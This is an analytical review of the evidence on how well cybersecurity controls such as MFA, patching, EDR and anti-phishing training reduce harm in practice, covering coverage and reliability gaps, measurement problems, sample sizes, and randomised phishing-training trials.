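# How well cybersecurity controls work in practice, and what this means for evaluating AI security

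## What security controls are and what it means for one to work

A security control is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack on an organisation's computer systems. Examples include a firewall, a lock on the server room, a rule about who may approve payments and a security course for new staff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose terms much of the field uses, describes controls in its glossary as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means keeping data secret, unaltered and available to the people who need it.

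Organisations spend a great deal on these measures, and the companies that develop advanced AI rely on the same ones to keep thieves away from their models. How much harm any given control prevents is a separate matter, and a surprisingly obscure one. (In AI safety research "control" also names a programme for limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. Security controls are something else.)

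### Four common controls

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. An attacker who has guessed, bought or stolen the password still can't log in without the second proof.

Some software flaws, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read data or run commands. A patch changes the installed program to correct such a flaw, and once it is in effect, attacks that depend on the flaw stop working. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that only a patch, an update or an upgrade to a version without the flaw removes the vulnerability completely without removing functionality.

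Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack and can act on them. It matters most once an attacker has got in. *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, by the vendor Sophos, describes small programs on each laptop and server that record activity, so that a security team can investigate and cut off an affected machine before the attack spreads.

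Staff training mostly covers phishing messages, which trick the reader into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page. A trained employee is supposed to recognise the message, avoid clicking the link and report it.

The four differ in how many things have to go right. In *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, the FAIR Institute, an industry body that promotes measuring risk in numbers, separates a control from its functions, much as anatomy differs from physiology. Detection requires all three of its functions: something must record the activity, someone or something must review the record, and the reviewer must be able to tell an attack from ordinary work. A company can therefore own an excellent logging system and detect nothing because nobody reads the logs.

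### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine distinguishes a drug's efficacy from its effectiveness. Efficacy is the drug's effect in a trial, where researchers choose the patients, fix the dose and check that people take it. Effectiveness is its effect in ordinary use, where patients miss doses and doctors prescribe the drug to people quite unlike those in the trial.

The efficacy of a security control is how much it reduces successful attacks when it is present and working as designed. Its effectiveness is how much it reduces successful attacks or losses as organisations run it in practice. The gap between the two is due to implementation failure, which means the control is absent, misconfigured, out of date, switched off or ignored where it was supposed to work.

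The analogy is imperfect because a vaccine is nearly the same product for everyone who receives it, whereas "MFA" covers a range of setups, as Woods and Seymour (2024) observe in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. One company requires the second proof from every user every day, while another requires it only from network administrators and lets a login last indefinitely. Both will answer yes when asked whether they have MFA, so even the efficacy of "MFA" is an average over quite different implementations.

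NIST defines *Security Control Effectiveness* as how correctly an organisation has implemented its security plan and how well that plan meets the organisation's needs and risk tolerance. If the plan calls for controls that achieve little, an organisation could do well on this measure without having fewer intrusions.

Public advice can confuse a control's efficacy with how well a person or company is protected overall. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says in its *Multifactor Authentication* guidance that using MFA on their accounts makes readers 99% less likely to be hacked. A figure like that is plausible as the efficacy of MFA for an account that has it, but it doesn't cover data lost through an account without MFA, an unpatched server or a stolen laptop.

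### A formula for the gap

A little arithmetic shows how much can go missing between efficacy and effectiveness. Take a company's accounts as the things to protect, and define:

- c, the coverage: the share of accounts needing the control that actually have it;
- w, the share of those in which the control works as designed;
- e, the efficacy of the control against the attacks it meets;
- R, the average reduction in risk across all the accounts.

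Suppose each account would face the same risk r without the control. A share c × w of the accounts has working protection, and their risk falls to r × (1 − e). The rest stay at r. The average risk is then r × (1 − c × w × e), which gives

R = c × w × e.

With coverage of 0.9, a working share of 0.9 and an efficacy of 0.99, R is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.80. A control that stops 99% of attacks where it works therefore cuts the company's average risk by about 80%. The remaining 20% is some twenty times the 1% a buyer would expect from the efficacy figure, and about 96% of it comes from accounts where MFA is missing or broken. Switching to a product that stops 99.9% of attacks would raise R by less than one percentage point, while extending coverage from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise it by more than four.

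Risk modellers already use versions of this formula. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) lists capability, coverage and reliability as the three attributes to assess. The *Control effectiveness* page of CRML, a small open-source language for describing risk models, gives a formula that multiplies three equivalent terms.

The value of w depends on how often a control breaks and how long it stays broken. The FAIR Institute calculates that a control that fails once a year and stays down for 36 days works about 91% of the time. If the organisation notices and repairs the fault within a week, this rises to 98%. In another of the institute's examples, an invented company has a web application firewall, a filter that blocks attacks on a website. The filter is perfect when it works, but it breaks twice a year, and each fault lasts 45 days on average because staff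 check the filter only every 90 days. It cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to about 2%, whereas a filter that never broke would cut it to zero.

Patching shows why w needs checking. A patch may take effect only after a restart, and restoring a machine from backup later can bring back the vulnerable version. An inventory that records only the installation would count the machine as safe in both cases. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore recommend confirming that each patch is installed and in effect, then monitoring that it stays that way.

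The formula's most important assumption is that attackers do not seek out the gaps. If they do, the unprotected tenth of accounts will receive far more than a tenth of the attacks. Even if they don't, R will be too high if the accounts without the control are the ones at greatest risk, such as old, forgotten administrator accounts. The formula also treats a broken control as worthless, but some broken controls still give partial protection. For example, antivirus software that is a month out of date still catches malware from last year.

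Different controls can also develop faults at the same time, which matters when an organisation multiplies such figures across several layers of defence. *Control Physiology*, a 2026 simulation of ransomware attacks on a hospital (ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays), compared its simulated controls with the FAIR formula for operational efficacy, which multiplies the equivalents of w and e. The results differed from the formula by about 17% because outside events degraded several controls at once. The difference disappeared when each control degraded for its own internal reasons. This result comes from a simulation rather than real hospitals, but it suggests that multiplying the figures gives a first estimate at best.

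### What to count

"Risk" in the formula has to mean the risk of something, and researchers have counted very different things. Roughly in order of closeness to real harm, they are:

1. clicks on phishing messages;
2. compromised accounts, meaning accounts that an attacker has got into;
3. infected devices;
4. insurance claims;
5. financial loss.

The first three are easier to observe in large numbers, but organisations care about the last two. Improving one may not improve the next. Suppose training halves the share of staff who click on a phishing message, from 10% to 5%. In a company of 1,000 people, 50 would still click, and an attacker may need only one of them. If the company also has working MFA, many of the clicks that training prevented would have done no harm anyway, so the training prevents less harm than the halving suggests.

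Similarly, a control can greatly reduce the risk to each account while doing much less to reduce the chance that an organisation has any compromised accounts. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. It should expect ten compromised accounts and will almost certainly have at least one. An MFA rollout with R = 0.80 reduces the expected number to two, but the chance of at least one is still about 86%. Whether the rollout "worked" then depends on whether two intrusions do much less damage than ten, which depends on what each account can reach and how quickly the security team reacts.

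Infections are also an indirect measure of harm. Woods and Seymour note that devices on a network regularly get infected, and that a firm's security team may deal with the infections before any data leaves the network or any work stops. An insurance claim by definition reflects a tangible loss, but insurers settle some incidents without a formal claim, and claims data exclude uninsured firms. Financial loss is the natural final measure, but it is hard to analyze statistically because a few very large losses can dominate the total in a modest sample.

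Some controls act on only part of this ladder. Backups don't reduce the number of infections, but they can save a company from paying a ransom. EDR may increase the number of recorded infections, because it finds ones that would previously have gone unnoticed. A study that counted infections would therefore underrate both.

Much research stays in the laboratory, below the first rung. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed 151 works and found that each research tradition used a different measure: accuracy for intrusion detection software, response speed for incident teams, and retained knowledge for training courses. Le declined to combine these into one estimate, arguing that the result would be meaningless. Accuracy results also conflict. One comparison of detection algorithms ranked random forest first, at 99.9%, while others ranked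 neural networks first. Le attributes the conflict mainly to differences in how the researchers set up their tests.

### Relative risk and odds ratios

Studies of controls usually report one of two ratios. The relative risk is the share of the group with the control that suffers the outcome, divided by the same share in the group without the control. The odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the second's, where a group's odds are the number who suffer the outcome divided by the number who do not. The figures below are invented.

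| Outcome | With the control | Without it | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim within a year | 20 of 1,000 firms | 50 of 1,000 firms | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Click on a phishing message | 200 of 1,000 staff | 500 of 1,000 staff | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In both rows the control is associated with a 60% lower risk. Claims are rare, with odds of 20 to 980 with the control and 50 to 950 without it, so the odds ratio (0.39) is close to the relative risk (0.40). Clicks are common, with odds of 200 to 800 and 500 to 500, so the odds ratio is 0.25, and a reader who mistook it for a relative risk would think the control reduced risk by 75%. Some authors also report the inverse of the relative risk, in which case the first row would be reported as firms without the control being 2.5 times as likely to claim.

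Neither ratio gives the absolute reduction in risk. The relative risk is 0.40 whether the share of firms making a claim falls from 5% to 2% or from 0.05% to 0.02%, but the first fall means three fewer firms in every hundred make a claim, and the second means three fewer in every ten thousand. The ratios also don't show that the control caused the difference, since firms that adopt a control may differ from the rest in other ways.

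Two sound studies of the same product could also report 99% and 80% because they compare different groups. A study that compares accounts with working MFA to accounts with none estimates something close to e. A study that compares firms that report having MFA to firms that do not gives a figure nearer to R, because its result already includes the effects of incomplete coverage and faults.

### What researchers had found by 2021

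Despite all the advice on security controls, there is no settled ranking of them, and people in the field have complained about this for years. Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues wrote in *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* (2016) that there was generally no framework for quantifying the benefits of the controls experts regard as essential. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) found that policymakers still could not compare interventions by how much they reduce harm.

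CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, ran into the problem when it needed a short list of controls for local governments. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how CACR discarded every source that did not publish its method, which left three. CACR then gave each control a point for each of the three sources that included it, and twelve controls scored highest. Three of the twelve are forms of MFA, while general software patching, EDR and staff training did not make the list. The exercise is more careful than most, but the score measures agreement between three sources and does not measure how many attacks any of the twelve prevents.

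*SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) is the most direct attempt in the academic literature to answer which security interventions effectively reduce harm. It collected empirical studies and concluded that the answer is "unavailable based on current evidence", as quoted by Woods and Seymour.

Woods and Böhme still found that measures of security helped to explain who suffered compromises in studies that accounted for each organisation's threat and exposure. Simpler comparisons can make security look harmful, because higher spending and even installing updates go along with more compromises. A bank, for example, may spend heavily on security because it attracts so many attackers. The studies could not estimate the size of each control's effect or rank the controls. Woods and Seymour later offered a tentative ranking by adding data from insurers and security companies, and it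 put prompt patching, which is not among CACR's twelve, in second place.

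## Why effectiveness is hard to establish even in principle

Researchers have struggled to rank security controls partly because they have had too little data. But more data would not settle everything, because some of the most common claims about security are compatible with any data.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Cormac Herley made this argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), using the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

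To refute the claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure, someone would have to find a secure password with seven or fewer. But a secure password is one that no attacker will ever guess, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a supporter of the rule could still reply that the attack hadn't come yet.

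More generally, a control is necessary if every system that will never suffer a bad outcome has it. A counterexample would be a system that lacks the control and will never suffer a bad outcome. Although a breach proves that a system can suffer a bad outcome, no observation can prove that a system never will, so nobody can produce the counterexample.

Breaches don't show whether a control works. Supporters count a breach at a firm without the control as evidence in its favour, but when a firm with the control is breached, they can say that the control was necessary but not sufficient and blame something else. A single breach of the second kind disproves only the claim that the control is sufficient.

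Many practitioners would make the softer claim that a control improves security. A researcher could test this by comparing people who use the control with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, Herley gives three reasons why a supporter of the control might not accept the result. The control may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. Attackers may, for now, have an easier route than the one the control blocks. Or the attack may be too rare for a study of that size to show a difference. These reasons are often true, but people can also use them to keep defending a control that is useless.

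Lists of recommended controls can therefore grow but not shrink, because a new attack, or even a plausible idea for one, justifies adding a control, and no observation justifies removing one. Password advice shows how demanding the result can be. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from exposing the others. If it is also necessary, someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords must memorise about 4,525 bits: 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which password belongs to which account. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

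No one can rank controls whose justifications rest on different untested assumptions. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed greatly about how important different pieces of advice for users were. Even small questions stay open. In the lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley recalled a dispute over whether login pages should hide passwords behind dots. The security expert Bruce Schneier took a side in June 2009 and conceded a week later that he had probably been wrong.

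The argument applies only to claims that a control is necessary, or that it improves security in some sense separate from outcomes. An organisation deciding how to spend its budget doesn't need either kind of claim. It needs to know how many fewer incidents it would have with the control. A claim about outcomes, such as "firms that install critical patches within a week will make a third fewer insurance claims next year", can turn out to be wrong. Herley accepts this, and proposes that anyone who recommends a control should state specific conditions under which it ought to make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

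Controls are sometimes dropped from the list of recommendations. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of the rule that passwords must contain capitals, digits and special characters. The computer scientists Morris and Thompson recommended it in the late 1970s, expecting that users would then choose random-looking strings. Hardly anyone checked whether they did for three decades. When researchers measured real passwords, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. Others tested forced password changes and found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

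These studies tested the step on which the rules depended, but only after thirty years, and found that it failed. That doesn't prove the rules unnecessary in Herley's sense, but it can be enough in practice. Spring, Moore and Pym report in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) that governments now draw on academic research for their password advice.

### From a proof to a running system

Another way to avoid waiting for breaches is to prove mathematically that a system is secure, as cryptographers often do. Such a proof shows that if certain assumptions hold, no attacker can carry out a particular attack, but only observation can show whether a real computer satisfies those assumptions. Herley and van Oorschot therefore argue that a proof about a model guarantees something about a real system only if the link between the two is as rigorous as the proof.

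One example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. Researchers proved a variant of it secure, but others then found an attack on that variant. The proof was mathematically correct, but its model left out the different ways in which real implementations report errors. An attacker could recover small amounts of the protected information by watching how the receiving computer responded.

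Even a very simple deduction, such as that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit one, needs an assumption about the world. This one is true if the attacker has to guess the key and can try every 64-bit key but not every 128-bit key. If the attacker can steal the key, its length makes no difference.

Herley and van Oorschot still see considerable value in proofs, because a proof focuses doubt on its assumptions. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over an open line, rests on a small number of well-understood assumptions. After reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it in practice, researchers could use those assumptions to work out where the weakness might lie. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as normal progress, in which each counterexample to a security claim leads to a better claim.

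In the formula R = c × w × e, a proof can support a high efficacy e against the attacks in its model. It gives no information about coverage c or the working share w, which may account for much of the shortfall in practice.

### How many organisations a study needs

Since proofs can't replace observation, researchers have to count incidents, and serious incidents are rare. (Rarity also means that most of a detection tool's alarms can be false, which is a separate problem.) Suppose that 1% of organisations suffer a serious incident each year and that a control halves this to 0.5%. A standard formula gives the number of organisations, n, that a study needs in each group:

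n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the control. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a useless control would appear to make a difference in one study in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the bracket comes to 0.014875 and the divisor to 0.000025, so n is about 4,700. The study would have to follow about 9,400 organisations across the two groups for a year, and would compare around 47 incidents in one group with 23 or 24 in the other. With 500 organisations in each group, the expected numbers would be five incidents and two or three, and the study would miss the effect more than four times out of five.

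Most practical questions are harder than this one. Some insurers have claims rates far below 1%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour) quotes a claims frequency of 0.12% for the insurer At-Bay. The table applies the same formula to that rate and to some invented ones, treating them all as yearly.

| Comparison | Yearly rates | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| No control against one that halves incidents | 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
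| No control against one that cuts incidents by a fifth | 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 |
| No control against one that halves claims at At-Bay's rate | 0.12% and 0.06% | 39,000 |
| A control that halves incidents against one that cuts them by 60% | 0.5% and 0.4% | 70,000 |

Ranking controls requires comparisons like the one in the last row. If an attack hits one user in a million each year (Herley's example rate), a study of a control that halves that rate would need about 47 million users in each group.

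By contrast, a study of whether training reduces clicks on a phishing message from 10% to 5% needs only about 430 people in each group. This largely explains why researchers so often count clicks and compromised accounts instead of losses. They could also run studies for longer, since following the same organisations for two years instead of one gives roughly twice as many incidents, but the control and the attacks on it may change in that time. Woods and Seymour discarded studies from before 2017 because they could not tell whether the findings still applied after the rise of ransomware.

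The calculation also assumes that researchers learn of every incident. Spring and colleagues note that organisations may fail to disclose vulnerabilities because of ignorance, fear of financial risk, legal obligations or concern for their reputation, and that similar biases affect many kinds of security evidence. If half the incidents in each group go unrecorded, the recorded rates fall to 0.5% and 0.25%, and the study needs about 9,400 organisations in each group. If only one incident in ten is recorded, it needs 47,000.

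Under-reporting leaves the relative risk unchanged if it is equal in both groups, but otherwise distorts it, and a larger sample doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose a monitoring tool cuts the incident rate from 1% to 0.5%, but firms with the tool notice 80% of their incidents while firms without it notice 40%. Both groups then report a rate of 0.4%, and the tool appears to have no effect.

### Attackers who adapt

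Attackers can respond to a control by moving to firms that lack it. Medical trials also have to cope with rare outcomes, but heart disease does not move from patients who take a drug to patients who don't. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 firms are breached each year. Half of the firms adopt a control, and attackers switch to the other 500, where they breach ten firms. A study would find no breaches among the protected firms and a rate of 2% among the rest, so the control would look perfect even though the total number of victims had not changed.

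Assigning the control at random would not remove this problem, because attacks diverted from the protected group would still fall on the comparison group. To detect displacement, researchers would have to compare whole populations, such as industries where many firms have the control and industries where few do. Each industry then counts as a single observation, which makes the sample-size problem much worse. Displacement also matters less to a firm buying the control than to a government subsidising it. Without the control, the protected firms in the example would have expected about five of the ten breaches, and they suffered none, so their money was well spent. A government subsidy for the control would not have reduced the total number of breaches.

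Efficacy can also fall as a control spreads. Suppose a bypass costs an attacker K to develop and each protected account it opens is worth v. If a share c of N accounts have the control, developing the bypass is profitable once c × N × v exceeds K. With ten million accounts worth $1 each and a bypass that costs $1 million, that happens when coverage passes 10%. A trial at 1% coverage could find high efficacy that no longer holds at 50%, even though the product is the same.

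Attackers' choices matter in a third way, because attackers pick the weaknesses that are worth their effort. Such and colleagues (2019) tested on paper a British government scheme of basic controls called Cyber Essentials, using four invented firms and 200 real vulnerabilities drawn at random. Of these vulnerabilities, 137 could have affected the firms, and the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below this, partly because attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random and only about 5% are ever exploited. If the few that the controls missed were among that 5%, they would account for a much larger share of real attacks than of the sample.

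Herley and van Oorschot reject the view, held by some experts, that adaptive opponents put security beyond ordinary scientific methods. They note that biologists study pathogens, which also evolve. Herley adds that attackers have limited knowledge and money, and that switching methods usually takes effort or money, so blocking one method should prevent some attacks rather than just divert them. This is plausible, but neither work measures the share of attacks prevented. That share probably differs between criminals who attack in bulk and will accept any victim, and spies who want one organisation's secrets. If a control stops one method, spies will look for another way into the same organisation.

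### A market where buyers cannot judge quality

If researchers studying thousands of firms have trouble telling which controls work, a single buyer can hardly do better. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what may happen in a market where buyers have trouble judging quality. He called it a market for "lemons", an American term for bad used cars.

Suppose a good product costs 80 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a poor one costs 20 and is worth 40. Buyers who can't tell them apart and expect an even mix will pay at most 70. Makers of the good product lose money at that price and leave the market, even though the product is worth more to buyers than it costs to make. Buyers then learn that only poor products remain and offer no more than 40.

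A firm could own a security product for many years without learning whether it works, whereas the buyer of a bad car finds out when it breaks down. If the firm's yearly risk of a serious incident is 1%, it has a 99% chance of a year without one if the product is worthless, and a 99.5% chance if the product halves the risk.

Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) uses Akerlof's account to explain why security products disappoint their buyers. Joseph Hubback, the consultant who wrote it, interviewed more than 100 people one-to-one and in confidence between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers, the executives who run security at large organisations. The rest included vendors, company leaders, product testers and officials. Hubback approached them for their expertise, so they are not a random sample of the industry.

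Ninety percent of the interviewees said security technology has an efficacy problem. Debate Security uses "efficacy" broadly, to include how easy a product is to run and how trustworthy its maker is. When Hubback asked how organisations evaluate efficacy, none of the interviewees referred to a common definition, and many said they had never thought about the question. More than half of the security officers mentioned advice from peers as a key part of their buying decisions, while only about a fifth mentioned penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. One technology chief estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, and that 1% test it fully. A telecommunications company put the cost of each detailed set of tests at hundreds of thousands of dollars. About two thirds of the interviewees wanted independent, transparent assessment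 of products.

The interviews are good evidence of how large organisations buy security products, because the interviewees were describing their own work. They are much weaker evidence that the products fail, because Hubback collected opinions and counted no incidents. The economic explanation has the least support. Hubback presented it to the interviewees after the open questions, and everyone who saw an efficacy problem agreed, but people often agree with a reasonable explanation that an interviewer offers.

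Garrison Technology, a security vendor, also paid for Hubback's time. The sponsors helped with the analysis, but Hubback kept editorial control. Debate Security lists Garrison among the vendors that supply the most secure environments, and such vendors stand to gain if buyers demand stricter testing.

Another difficulty with the lemons account is that Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad. A security vendor knows its product's flaws better than a customer does, but may know as little as the customer does about how many breaches the product prevents. If so, making vendors disclose what they know would only partly fix the market, because someone would still have to measure the outcomes.

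### Acting on correlation and technical understanding

Spring and colleagues think that complaints about unfalsifiable claims apply the wrong standard. They associate Popper's test with an older philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. Biologists, for example, mostly explain a phenomenon by its mechanism, meaning the parts and activities that produce it, and check the explanation against several kinds of evidence. Meteorology is a science even though meteorologists can't create hurricanes for an experiment. Researchers also need knowledge of mechanisms to decide what to test in a randomised trial. On this view, case studies, natural experiments, models and trials are all legitimate methods, and security researchers are already practising a science.

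Few of the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed could establish cause and effect, but they call correlation supported by technical understanding "a reliable way forward". They cite Spring and colleagues, who argue more generally that different kinds of evidence should support each other.

Technical understanding helps separate believable correlations from doubtful ones. Firms that patch quickly make fewer insurance claims, and the mechanism is obvious. After an attack, 69% of firms with MFA pay the ransom, compared with 81% of firms without it. But MFA does nothing to restore locked data, so Woods and Seymour suspect that firms with MFA simply have better security overall.

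Understanding how software works is much less help in predicting the size of a control's effect than its direction. An engineer can say with confidence that a patch will stop attacks that depend on a certain flaw, but can't tell from the software how many of next year's attackers would have used that flaw, or how many of them will find another way in. Knowing the direction of the effect may be enough to decide on a cheap control. It usually isn't enough to choose between two expensive ones, because both probably help and the question is which helps more.

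A control with a plausible mechanism can also fail in ordinary use, as the old password rules did. Spring and colleagues give the example of a meter that shows users how strong their new password is. People who saw the meter in a laboratory experiment chose better passwords, but it had no discernible effect in a longer field experiment on accounts that mattered little to their owners.

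## Randomised trials of anti-phishing training

Researchers have also tested staff training in ordinary use, with far more participants than for the password meter. The best of these tests are randomised trials, which assign the control by chance so that, on average, the groups differ in nothing else. By contrast, firms that choose to adopt a control usually differ from other firms in other ways too.

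Training is better suited to randomised trials than most controls. An employer can train half of its staff and leave the other half untrained for a few months, but few would leave half of their accounts without MFA. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing messages, so they can measure the result. Clicks on these messages are also so common that one hospital has enough staff for a study, whereas a study of serious incidents could need thousands of organisations.

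Most of the trials test embedded training. The employer sends a simulated phishing message, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake and gives advice on spotting future phishing messages. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake. Many employers also require a yearly course, typically videos and a quiz.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most informative trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees, whom the hospital had randomly assigned to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only a "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson: a page of general tips, an interactive exercise with general questions,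 or a version of either one tailored to the message that had just fooled them. The hospital sent each person one message a month for eight months, using ten lures (the stories that messages tell to get a click) in varied order.

Trained staff failed only slightly less often than the control group. On average across the ten lures, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjustment for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds ratio was 0.905, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.863 to 0.950. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

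The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. The table shows the click rates for five of the ten lures, with the four trained groups averaged.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

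Trained staff clicked on the login message about a third as often as untrained staff. But nearly a third of all staff fell for the message about vacation policy, and trained staff were no better at resisting it than untrained staff.

Ho and colleagues also examined the yearly course. Every employee had to take it, so there was no untrained group, and they compared people by how long ago they had taken it. Those who had just finished did not do detectably better, even though earlier studies had found that what people learn from such courses fades within one to five months. Each further 30 days since the course was associated with 0.998 times the odds of failing, which is no detectable difference and, if anything, the opposite of what fading would produce. This part of the study is correlational, because the timing of the course was not randomised. It would also miss a benefit that lasted for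 years without fading, although the earlier studies make such a benefit unlikely.

### Why the lessons had so little effect

Embedded training reaches only the people who click. In a typical round, about 10% of staff clicked, and the rest received no lesson. Many people who avoided one message clicked on a later one. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

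Over half of the 15,332 lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only about 24% of them. If 10% of staff click in a given month and 24% of those finish the lesson, only two or three employees in a hundred complete one that month. In the formula R = c × w × e, coverage (c) and the working share (w) were both so low that even an excellent lesson could hardly have changed the hospital's average.

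People completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so fatigue does not seem to be the reason. Ho and colleagues think employees treat security as secondary to their work. Volunteers in laboratory studies come to be trained, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. This probably helps explain why laboratory results are so much better.

The 1.7-point difference is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had never clicked and so had never seen a lesson. The effect on those who had seen one was presumably larger. But an employer deciding whether to pay for embedded training needs the average, because it can't know in advance who will click.

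Among staff whom the hospital had assigned to interactive lessons, those who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who completed none. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because staff chose whether to finish them, and people who answer every question in an exercise they could have closed may already be more careful.

Ho and colleagues accept that this is possible, but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because people who completed a static page did no better than people who left it. Their argument is weakened by the fact that completing a static page takes one click on a button at the bottom, so it is a poorer sign of a careful person than completing an exercise. Comparing the groups as the hospital assigned them avoids this problem and shows almost no advantage for interactive lessons. Averaged over the ten lures, the failure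 rate was 12.0% in the interactive groups and 12.1% in the static ones.

### Trials at other organisations

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory lessons given before any simulated attack. At a US financial technology company, 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz, and another 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample messages. A control group of 462 received no training until the study ended. Each of the 12,511 people then received one simulated phishing message.

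Of the trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear 45% of the time (p = 0.450). Trained staff reported the message slightly more often (9.7% against 8.9%), but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.417).

The paper's title is stronger than these figures support. The company had to train almost everyone that year to meet its compliance requirements, so the control group was small and the margin of error is wide. By the standard formula, the click rate among trained staff could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower to about 3.5 points higher than in the control group. The 1.7-point benefit at UC San Diego lies within that range. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Each person also received only one message,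 so the trial didn't measure how anyone's behaviour changed over time.

Uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the result, because 11% to 13% of each group did not complete the study. The company had recruited 14,051 people. Le argues that the most useful thing a phishing study can publish is a diagram, standard in medical trials, showing how many people the researchers assigned, followed up and analysed. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a department where many people clicked dropped out of the study.

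Rozema and Davis also provide the first large workplace test of the NIST Phish Scale, a standard way to rate how hard a phishing message is to recognise. The scale counts the visible clues that could give a message away, such as misspellings or strange addresses, and rates how well the message's story fits the recipient's work. Greene, Steves and colleagues at NIST had already studied this fit in *User Context* (2018), using four and a half years of workplace phishing exercises. In Rozema and Davis's test, security staff at the financial company rated 19 messages before anyone received them. The click rate was 7.0% for easy messages, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

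Training may have helped with the hard messages. Its apparent effect was nine to ten percentage points more favourable on them than on easy ones, and an overall test of whether the effect varied with difficulty gave p = 0.014. Rozema and Davis call this non-significant, although it is significant at the usual 5% level. But if the messages were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one. The pattern also implies that training made people more likely to click on easy messages, which is hard to explain. The result needs to be replicated before it can be relied on.

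In the longest trial, employees who were shown training clicked on simulated phishing messages more often than those who were not. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight such messages to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page after falling for a message, though they were free to ignore it. That half clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of messages, and the other half clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%.

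One possible reason is that the page falsely reassured employees. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation remains a guess.

In a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of being reminded that phishing exists. They sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing messages over six weeks. Employees who received training did better than an untrained control group. But employees who received only a warning about the consequences of further failures did at least as well, which suggests that the reminder helps and the content adds little. Neither requiring the most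 susceptible employees to work through the lesson nor rewarding employees for reporting brought a significant improvement.

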